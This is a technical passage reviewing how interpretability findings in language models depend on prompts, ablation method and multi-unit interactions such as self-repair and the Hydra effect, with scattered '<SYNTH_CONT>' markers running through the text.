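Wu and colleagues tested both methods on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with the same three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The new method's circuits overlapped more than the older method's or about as much, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. Both methods used the same models and prompts, so where the overlap rose, some of the older method's instability must have come from its estimates.

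### Is variation between single prompts benign?

A circuit can match the model well on average and still score terribly on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this sample-wise variance is largely benign. Their argument concerns a measure called unfaithfulness:

U = |1 − Q_c/Q|

Q is the change in the full model's score between the altered and original prompts. Q_c is the same change when only the circuit responds to the original prompt and all other edges keep their values from the altered prompt. A perfect circuit has U = 0.

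On one subject–verb prompt, U was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges but rose to around 80 for larger circuits. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme values usually occur where Q is close to zero. U divides the gap between circuit and model by Q, so if Q is 0.01 and Q_c is 0.21, U is 20 even though the circuit's score is off by only 0.2. The gap itself tended to be smaller on prompts with a small Q.

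This is a good reason not to read a huge U as a failure of the circuit, but it does not apply to the results of Méloux and colleagues. They measured the effects of individual edges and did not divide them by Q for each prompt. Their coefficient of variation divides by the edge's mean effect over all prompts, which can also be close to zero. The coefficient can therefore exaggerate the variability of an edge with a tiny average effect, but a single prompt with a small Q cannot inflate it as it does U.

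Wu and colleagues' explanation implies that edges' effects vary. In their method, the scores of any set of edges through which all information must pass add up to Q, so the scores must change when Q does. They also found that the scores of the most important edges increase more than those of other edges on prompts where Q is larger.

Some of the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured may thus reflect how strongly the model favours the right answer on each prompt, rather than which edges produce that preference. Plotting each edge's exact effect against Q would test this. If the two are proportional, the edge contributes the same share of the model's preference on every prompt, even though the size of its effect varies.

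### The same template with rarer words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varies how common the words in the prompt are while keeping the task and template the same. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five words again, after which the model should copy the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition with words from all four.

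They searched for circuits with ACDC, which goes through the edges and removes each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a set KL divergence. They ran the search on three independent samples of words and prompts for each combination of five conditions and five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

The first two columns of numbers in the table are average Jaccard indices. For the last column, the researchers took the edges that the search found in only one of the five conditions, added them to the edges found in all five, and measured how much accuracy rose. The percentage is the average rise in the other conditions, relative to the rise in the condition where the search found the edges.

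| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit in other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits had little in common whether they were for the same condition or different ones. The repeated samples show that most of the difference between the rare-word and common-word circuits would have appeared without any change in word frequency, which had a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges the search kept. A researcher with only one circuit per condition might have concluded from the low overlap that the model processes rare and common words differently.

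Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits reflect one mechanism. They think that the model has several interchangeable routes for the same computation, and that small differences in the data determine which of them the search keeps. Circuits found on one sample had 0.990 to 1.017 times the original accuracy on another sample from the same band. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuit.

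In Pythia-1.4B, however, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. This supports their explanation, but it also means that circuits with the same mechanism are not always interchangeable in practice.

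To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, they also trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. Ablations confirmed that each rule relied on different components, and the same tests found differences in both structure and function. The tests could still have missed a frequency-specific mechanism within a single edge, such as one that operates only at certain token positions.

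The attention heads were more stable than the edges. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which is what this copying task requires. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B with this attention pattern were in the part of the circuit shared by all five conditions. Two studies could therefore find the same important heads and still report very different edges.

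### Rephrasings

Changing the wording seems to have a larger effect. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups with almost no circuit edges in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

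Random error cannot easily explain this pattern, because it would make the circuits differ between prompts but would not group them by template. The average overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing need not conflict with this result. Their circuits come from averages over whole datasets, which can be similar even when individual prompts use quite different edges.

It is less clear that the model computes the answer differently for each group of templates, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with little overlap can be interchangeable. One could test this by running the circuit from each template on prompts from the others, with a second circuit from the same template for comparison. Wu and colleagues describe one case in which transfer failed. They tried to use a circuit from one sentence to make plural verbs more likely in another, but singular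 verbs became more likely. A single case does not show how often transfer fails.

If a unit's effect depends on the template, its average effect depends on the mix of templates. A head with an effect of 1.0 in one template and 0 in another averages 0.7 in a dataset where 70% of prompts use the first template and the rest use the second, and 0.3 in a dataset where only 30% use the first. Adding prompts in the same proportions makes each average more precise but doesn't bring the two averages closer together.

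### Other datasets

Switching datasets usually changes the wording, the subject and sometimes the possible answers at once. Michel and colleagues found a correlation of just over 0.5 between heads' effects on two datasets, which is low enough to allow for both real differences and noise. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) ran a more demanding test by choosing heads on one dataset and ablating them on others.

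Yang and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt had eight labelled examples, such as movie reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new item to label. They distinguished task recognition heads, which make the model answer with one of the labels, from task learning heads, which help it choose the right one. They selected both kinds by the direction of the heads' outputs instead of by ablation, so the measured effects did not influence the selection.

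In Llama3-8B, the top 3% of heads of each type (task recognition and task learning) were ablated, about 30 heads at a time, and the results were averaged over seven datasets. Ablating the task recognition heads lowered the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the task learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

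For the transfer test, Yang and colleagues took the task recognition heads found on SST-2, which contains movie reviews, and ablated them on the six other datasets. In three Llama models, both accuracy and the share of valid labels fell to near zero on MR, which also contains movie reviews, and on RTE and CB, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The effect was smaller on SNLI, which also concerns the relation between two sentences, and on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type. Yi-34B showed a large effect on SNLI instead of MR. Two Qwen models showed roughly the same pattern as the Llama models, but with smaller effects.

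The heads clearly matter beyond movie reviews, but one could not have predicted the size of their effect from the similarity of the tasks. SNLI is much closer to RTE than SST-2 is, yet the heads from SST-2 mattered more for RTE. Differences between near-total collapse and a moderate fall are probably too large to be sampling error in the test prompts, but they could still depend on which heads happened to rank in the top 3%, since the ranking used only 50 prompts. To test this, one could rank the heads again on other SST-2 prompts and repeat the ablation. If the differences between datasets remained the same, they would reflect the heads' role in each dataset.

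Yang and colleagues also changed the prompts in ways that should make particular heads unnecessary. When they replaced labels such as "negative" with arbitrary ones such as "0", ablating the task recognition heads had little effect. When they scrambled the letters in the example texts so that the model had nothing to learn from them, ablating the task learning heads had little effect. The second result could be a floor effect, because a model that has learned nothing from its examples has little accuracy to lose.

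A third change is more convincing. When they swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa, ablating the task learning heads raised accuracy, which a floor effect cannot explain. These heads probably help the model follow its examples, which lowers accuracy when the examples are wrong. Here the sign of the effect changes with the prompt, as the heads' proposed function predicts.

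### Other tasks

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for heads that matter for one type of calculation but not for others. He tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. He set each head to zero at every position and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. He then ranked heads by the fall on one type of prompt minus the largest fall on any other type.

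In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the top five heads for clock times lowered the log-probability by 1.875 nats on clock-time prompts and by at most 0.486 nats on any other type. The effect varied with the task, at least on the prompts tested. However, Quirke used only 25 items per type, with fixed templates, and selected the heads because they showed a large difference. Repeating the test on new items would show how much of that difference was luck. Changing the templates as well would help determine whether it belongs to clock times or to the wording.

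A simple classifier could also predict from the heads' activations which calculation the prompt required. Quirke then restored the leading head's normal activations at the prompt positions, which repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. These results might suggest that the head carries the instruction to add or subtract.

Quirke tested that idea by copying the head's activations from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts required the same calculation. The copied activations seem to have carried general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add. Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and calculation type, and none of those showed clean transfer.

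A failure of this kind is evidence against a stronger claim about what the head does, but it does not mean that the ablation effect failed to reproduce. A head can be necessary on every prompt about clock times without carrying anything that would make sense in a different prompt. The evidence against the stronger claim is not conclusive either, because Quirke had no example of a head in a real model known to carry such an instruction, and so could not confirm that the test would detect one.

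In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani compared six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the effect of every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of its prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual neurons.

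Results for heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts. In the median case, 88.6% of the components selected for a prompt belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts per task. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. The difference was 5.4 points with another method of estimating effects.

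This result applies more to MLP blocks than to heads. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits behind the 0.7-point figure. Most tasks probably need the same blocks, so removing them hurts performance across tasks. The estimation method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that the first method found for two different tasks.

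Neurons gave the opposite result. In the median case, only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a prompt belonged to the circuit for its task, but ablating that circuit damaged its own task far more than the others. Each model has about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons, so 3.9% of the top 10% is still roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons per prompt. A small share of the selected neurons therefore recurs and matters for the task, while the rest change from prompt to prompt.

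It is unclear whether those other neurons matter on some prompts and not on others. Li and Subramani chose them by estimated effects on single prompts, and a neuron just below the cutoff counts the same as one that does nothing. One could test this by ablating a sample of the occasionally selected neurons, one at a time, on all the prompts. If a neuron has a large effect on the prompts that selected it and almost none elsewhere, its role depends on the context. If its exact effect is small on every prompt, it was selected because the estimate was wrong. A similar moderate effect on every prompt would suggest that the neuron was selected only occasionally because its effect is close to the cutoff.

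## Experiments that change how a unit is removed

Researchers can also keep the unit and the prompts the same and change what they replace the unit's activation with. This can make the measured effect several times larger or smaller, or eliminate it, because each replacement removes something different from the model.

### What each replacement removes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. The same split works for a neuron. Let a(x) be the activation on input x, μ its average over a reference set R, and d(x) the deviation, so that a(x) = μ + d(x). The table shows how much each method subtracts from the activation.

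| Method | Value written in | Amount subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | μ + d(x) |
| Mean | μ | d(x) |
| Resample | a(x′), where x′ is a random input from R | d(x) − d(x′) |
| Counterfactual | a(x′), where x′ is an altered version of x | a(x) − a(x′) |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that harms the model least | a(x) − a* |

Zero ablation removes both the constant part of the activation and the part that varies across inputs. The constant part can matter a great deal because the later layers were trained with it present. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, so it tests only whether the model uses the variation. Resampling replaces the variation with that from another input, which may distort what the later layers compute.

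What counts as constant depends on the reference set. Consider an invented neuron whose activation averages 0.2 on general text and 3.0 on French text. On one French sentence its activation is 3.2, and the gradient of the score with respect to it is 0.5. The first-order effect of writing in a value r is (3.2 − r) × 0.5:

| Replacement | r | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 1.6 |
| Mean over general text | 0.2 | 1.5 |
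| Mean over French text | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Value from another French sentence | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The first two effects are large because the model depends on the neuron being on when the text is French, while the last two are small because changing how strongly it is on makes little difference. If a paper reports "mean ablation" without naming the reference set, the effect it measured could be either 1.5 or 0.1.

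### How many reference inputs

The size of the reference set matters too. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in activation. Let σ² be the variance of the activation, and let k be the model's sensitivity, which for simplicity is the same on every input. If the reference inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, the average KL divergence is

- zero: k(μ² + σ²)
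- mean: kσ²
- resample: 2kσ²

Resampling gives twice the effect of mean ablation, although both remove the same information, because the replacement varies as much as the original. An average over n reference inputs is a noisy estimate of μ, so ablating with it gives an effect of kσ²(1 + 1/n). With one reference input, the effect is the same as with resampling. With four, it is 25% larger than with an exact mean, and with a hundred it is 1% larger. Two teams that both use mean ablation can therefore get different effects because one averaged over fewer inputs.

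For text, researchers also have to decide whether to average over all token positions together or over each one separately. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts from the Mary and John task, separately at each position. Because the prompts vary in length, the average at the last position would come from the longest prompt alone and would contain information identifying that prompt. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. For zero ablation, they left the first position unchanged, which holds the same padding token in every prompt. Heads may attend to this token when nothing else in the text is relevant, so setting that position to zero as well is a stronger ablation, even though both procedures are called zero ablation.

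### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can harm the model by deleting information it needs about the current input or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Their example is a model that relies on one component to tell apart two inputs, x and x′. Without the component's information, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, which is a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from a fully confident right answer. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from x′ while the model processes x, the model puts all its probability on the wrong answer, and the divergence is infinite. Both replacements remove the same information, so the whole difference comes from spoofing.

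To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the activation with the constant

a* = the value of r that minimises the average over x in D of KL(x; r)

where KL(x; r) is the divergence between the predictions of the intact model and those of the model with r written in. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average divergence. Any fixed value does at best as well as a*, and a random value's expected divergence is an average over fixed values. If zero ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage therefore cannot come from missing information about the input, since a* contains none either. Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing.

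The comparison covered the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Counterfactual ablation used activations from the same sentence with different random names.

| Method | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
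| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the effect of zero ablation is nine times that of optimal ablation, and the effect of mean ablation is three times that of optimal ablation. The ratio of the median resampling effect to the median mean-ablation effect is about 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that the simple formula predicts, though the agreement may be partly luck because these are medians. The methods also rank components differently. The rank correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation is 0.590, so the two could produce quite different lists of important components.

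Optimal ablation gives the smallest effect by definition, so finding small effects is not evidence that it is the right method. The correlation of 0.907 is better evidence, but only for someone who already trusts counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation may also understate a unit's importance, because the constant is fitted to the task and may help the model in a way that the unit never did. Li and Janson acknowledge a similar problem for circuits, where optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task.

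Optimal ablation does not settle which ablation effect two papers should report, either. It replaces a unit's activation with a constant, a*, that depends on the prompts and the score, so two teams with different prompts will use different constants. There is no formula for a*, and Li and Janson searched for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean activation. The mean is optimal if the loss is the squared distance between outputs and the later layers respond linearly to the unit, with a slope unrelated to its activation, but real models are usually far from linear.

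### Twelve neurons with nearly constant activations

In the first of two experiments in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz found that whether ablating a group of neurons had any effect depended on whether they were set to zero or to another value. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The score was the margin, which is the logit difference between the right and wrong letters. Yavuz selected twelve neurons in layers 14 and 21, mainly by the measured effect of setting each one to zero, and intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

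Setting all twelve neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 30%. Setting twelve random neurons to zero changed it by about 0%. On ten new questions that were not used to choose the original twelve, setting those twelve to zero lowered the margin by 24%. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question in both sets.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin stayed the same when the other question had the same correct letter, and rose by 1% when it had the other one. Replacing the activations with their means over other questions had no effect. A typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from the neuron's mean on the other questions. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, a change about 5% as large as zeroing should move the margin by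 a little over 1%, or by less if the deviations partly cancel, which is about what Yavuz measured.

The neurons therefore provide a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer well, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular question. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because random neurons lack the large constant signal. Yavuz's selection method makes such a result more likely, since zeroing changes the largest activations most, whether or not they vary. The result is not inevitable, however, because for neurons that Yavuz selected on questions requiring two-step reasoning, replacing their activations with values from another question did about as much harm as zeroing them.

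The reference inputs in the first experiment were all questions about capitals in the same format. The neurons might signal that the prompt is a multiple-choice question. If so, replacing their activations with their average over ordinary text could lower the margin almost as much as setting them to zero did. Yavuz did not test this, so "no effect under mean ablation" applies only to means over similar questions.

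### When zero and mean ablation agree

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that zero and mean ablation agreed almost perfectly in most of their models (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*). They ablated coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons or heads. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, they located the 1% of coordinates that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these together and tested whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

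They then correlated the falls in accuracy under the two methods. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five of the seven models, but only 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. They explain that the average activation is close to zero in the five models, with a magnitude of about 0.0001 or less, but often clearly different from zero in GPT-2. They do not explain the lower figure for Gemma.

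This agreement is weak evidence that the choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't matter, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues calculated a single mean over all coordinates in all layers and wrote it into every ablated coordinate. Where that mean is 0.0001, mean ablation is practically the same as zero ablation, so the results could hardly have differed. The mean of a single coordinate may still be far from zero, because positive and negative coordinates cancel in the overall average. Giving each coordinate its own mean, as most studies do, would actually test whether the constant part matters, and it might produce much lower correlations.

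Averaged across their models, zero ablation lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points for the selected coordinates and 1.68 for random control coordinates. Under mean ablation, the figures were 7.88 and 5.82. The effect of the selected coordinates hardly changed, but the gap between the two shrank from about 5.9 points to 2.1. The two models in which the methods disagree probably account for most of this, since the two replacements were almost the same in the other five.

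The evidence that ablation methods agree is better for some attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing them lowered performance by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, while removing five random heads with zero ablation lowered it by 6.0%. The standard deviation across random samples of the data was about 6 points for each of the first two figures, so they are compatible. The constant part of the identified heads' output therefore seems to account for little of the effect, unlike in Yavuz's neurons.

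The top-ranked component can also stay the same across removal methods when effect sizes change. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tests them on factual recall by zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in values from a matched prompt. The MLP block in the first layer ranks first under all three methods, but how much swapping and ablation differ depends on whether the ablation uses zeros or means.

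Some researchers choose zero ablation because it gives clearer results. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often showed only weak differences between groups of heads. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tried both methods on neurons in models that score chatbot answers. They chose zero ablation because mean ablation results varied much more from model to model.

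These reasons are understandable, but a weak effect under mean ablation may itself be a finding. If replacing a head's output with its average barely affects the model, the variation in that output may not matter much for the task. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats a large effect under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some form. A paper that reports only the method with the larger or more consistent effects will make its units look more important, and a team that tries to reproduce the finding with mean ablation may well fail.

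### The most common value

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, introduced "peak ablation", which sets a unit to its most common value in a body of text. "Peak" refers to the peak of the histogram of the unit's values, not to the input on which the unit fires most strongly.

A unit's most common value can represent its inactive state better than its mean does. If a unit is at 0 on 60% of tokens and at 5 on the other 40%, its most common value is 0, but its mean is 2, a value it never takes. Pochinkov and colleagues found that some units' values have two separate peaks. Most units' values, though, are spread symmetrically around zero, so for them zero, the mean and the most common value are nearly the same.

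In one experiment, the neurons were the individual numbers in the attention heads' output vectors. The researchers ablated random selections of them in four models, starting with 10% and ending with all of them. Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact. Replacing half of the neurons' values reduced its accuracy to 51.3% with peaks, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Resampling reduced it to between 17.9% and 27.0%, depending on whether the new values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text.

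The differences between the three constants are small, and in an image model they were not statistically significant. Resampling did much more damage, for at least two possible reasons. Values taken together from another text can form a consistent but false signal, whereas a constant is the same for every text. Random characters are also nothing like the model's input, so their values probably did more damage than values from a similar sentence would have. The result does not show that resampling from closely matched prompts is equally destructive.

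### The same circuit with different scores

The replacement also affects how well a circuit seems to explain a task. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. For the Mary and John circuit, Wang and colleagues used the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

recovered = 100% × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

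Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit on its own kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. They had described the circuit as a set of edges between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads, which left all the edges between the circuit's heads in place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small variations in the method. When they ablated every edge outside the circuit instead, the average rose to nearly 150%, so the circuit on its own preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

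The score also rose with the number of reference sentences used to compute the mean, and a mean over only about four gave the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suggest that a mean over a few sentences still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards them, while a mean over many only removes the information. The formula kσ²(1 + 1/n) describes the same kind of noise for a single unit. A circuit test replaces most of the model at once, so the noise from all the ablated components can add up.

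Switching from means to resampled values reduced accuracy to zero for another circuit, which Pythia-2.8B uses to identify the sport a famous athlete plays. The original researchers had used means, while Miller and colleagues used values from prompts about other athletes. A model with no information about the athlete would still guess right a third of the time, because there are only three sports. Accuracy fell below that because a value from a prompt about an athlete in another sport makes the model choose that sport. This result does not refute the original claim, which was about where the model retrieves the fact rather than about a complete circuit.

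According to Miller and colleagues, the ablation method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Mean and resample ablation remove what varies across the reference set and preserve what is constant. If all the reference sentences end where a name should follow, the components outside the circuit can still indicate that the next word is a name, and the circuit only has to supply the right one. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next. A head that helps with that step would look important under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation, and both results would be correct.

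Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate heads or edges. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two made the same six choices. The phrase "we ablated the head" therefore almost never gives readers enough information to compare two published effects.

### Code that removes the wrong thing

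Sometimes the code does not remove the intended unit. Huang checked an existing program for ablating attention heads and found that it intervened one step too late.

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at every position. The attention block joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection. Each of the 768 resulting numbers combines contributions from all 12 heads, and the block adds these results to the residual stream. To remove one head, the code has to set that head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication, but the faulty program set 64 of the results to zero instead.

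Removing a head is different from zeroing one coordinate of the block's output. If a block's two heads contribute (3, 1) and (1, 2) to the residual stream, the block adds (4, 3). Removing the first head leaves (1, 2). Setting the first number of the output to zero leaves (0, 3), which removes part of both heads' contributions and keeps the rest of the first head's.

On the copying task, the correlation between the faulty method's effects and the correct ones was 0.057 across all 144 heads, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Two unrelated lists would share 0.17 heads on average, so the faulty ranking contained essentially no information about which heads matter most. The two measurements of a head differed by 0.067 nats on average, more than twice the mean effect of 0.029 nats for randomly drawn heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001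 and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

If one paper had used the faulty method and another the correct one, readers would probably have concluded that the effects of heads do not reproduce. Rerunning either program would not have exposed the mistake, because each gives the same numbers every time. Testing on new prompts might not have exposed it either, since removing the same arbitrary slice of the output can have a similar effect from one sample to the next. Huang wrote automatic tests to check that the intervention sets only the requested head's numbers to zero before the projection, and that the original output returns exactly when the intervention is switched off.

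Huang found a stable ranking of heads on the copying task using the correct method, with log-probability as the score. The right answer's log-probability averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic. The top five heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, and their mean effect on held-out data was 0.412 nats.

The evidence that these heads matter specifically for copying was already weak, and a larger rerun weakened it further. Huang ran it once, with 500 examples per task instead of 200, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The gap between the heads' effects on copying and on arithmetic fell from 0.139 to 0.056 nats, but the heads still had larger effects than both control groups. In DistilGPT2, the top five heads clearly passed the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats and a p-value of 0.001, although they were not the same heads as in GPT-2.

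Huang also reran all three experiments with unchanged settings, and each result file was identical to the original except for the time stamp. The specificity result for GPT-2 therefore reproduced exactly under the same settings, but it weakened with more data.

All of these effects were measured with zero ablation. Huang notes that a head never outputs exactly zero in training, so part of an effect may come from the unfamiliar zero output instead of the loss of the head's computation. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so every later layer receives whatever constant output they have. Replacing the heads' outputs with their means over other copying prompts would show how much of the 0.412 nats comes from removing that constant output, but Huang did not run this test.

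## Experiments that remove several units at once

An ablation measures a unit's contribution given the state of the rest of the model. If two heads can supply the same signal, removing either one alone may change little, while removing both may change a lot. Two studies can therefore report different effects for the same head if only one of them had already removed the other head.

### Direct and total effects

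A unit affects the logits both directly and by changing what later units do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two by what the experimenter allows to change:

- Total effect: replace the unit's output, let everything downstream recalculate, and measure the change in the score. This is the ordinary ablation effect.
- Direct effect: replace the unit's output, but hold every other unit at the value it had in the intact model.

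Suppose head A adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, a later head B adds 0.1, and a later neuron C subtracts 0.2. Without A, head B adds 0.3 and neuron C subtracts only 0.1.

| | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron C | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

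The direct effect of A is 0.5, but its total effect is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference self-repair. With effects counted as positive when the unit was helping,

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

Here it is 0.3, of which B accounts for 0.2 and C for 0.1.

The order of removal matters as well. Someone who removes A first and then B will attribute 0.2 to A and 0.3 to B. In the opposite order, B gets 0.1 and A gets 0.4. Both orders end at the same joint effect of 0.5, which is more than the sum of the two single effects. The usual measure of this is the interaction,

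I(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

which is 0.2 in the example. A positive value means that each unit partly covers for the loss of the other. It is zero if the effects simply add, and negative if removing both does less damage than the single effects would suggest, as when B only passes on a signal from A.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found this kind of compensation in the Mary and John task, where removing all three Name Mover Heads barely lowered the logit difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of the backup heads, 10.6 in GPT-2 small, adds only 0.07 to the preference for the right name in the intact model but 0.21 after the Name Mover Heads are removed, while a random comparison head stays near zero. Ablating 10.6 in the intact model would therefore make it look unimportant. Its attention is a better hint, since it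 already places a weight of 0.29 on the right name in the intact model.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole layer with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation should also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the top token after they ablated an earlier one. They called this the Hydra effect.

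Late MLP layers also changed. In the intact model they often lowered the logit of the top token, but they lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted the token was removed. In the middle layers, the two kinds of change together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

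A simple model from the same paper shows why a zero effect is ambiguous. Let a unit output x, which normally equals an input u, and let the final output be y = x + f. If f is always −x, the rest of the network cancels the unit's output, and y is 0 whether or not the unit is ablated. If f is 0 when the unit is intact and u when it is ablated, the rest of the network replaces the unit, and y is always u. Ablation has zero total effect in both cases, but the unit normally produces the final output only in the second.

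*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is closer to erasure. It proposes that some units already counteract a signal in the intact model and do so less when the signal shrinks, so no new mechanism has to activate. If that is right, a small total effect accurately measures the combined contribution of the unit and those that counteract it, and the direct effect overstates that contribution. It is less clear that this explains head 10.6, whose contribution was already positive and then tripled.

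Both processes may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. These heads retrieve information from earlier in the text. As they were removed, the net contribution of backup heads rose. The opposition from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens already in the text, had fallen almost to zero by the tenth removal, so it could hardly fall further. How much the model compensates for losing a head can therefore depend on how many similar heads are already missing.

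### Self-repair on ordinary text

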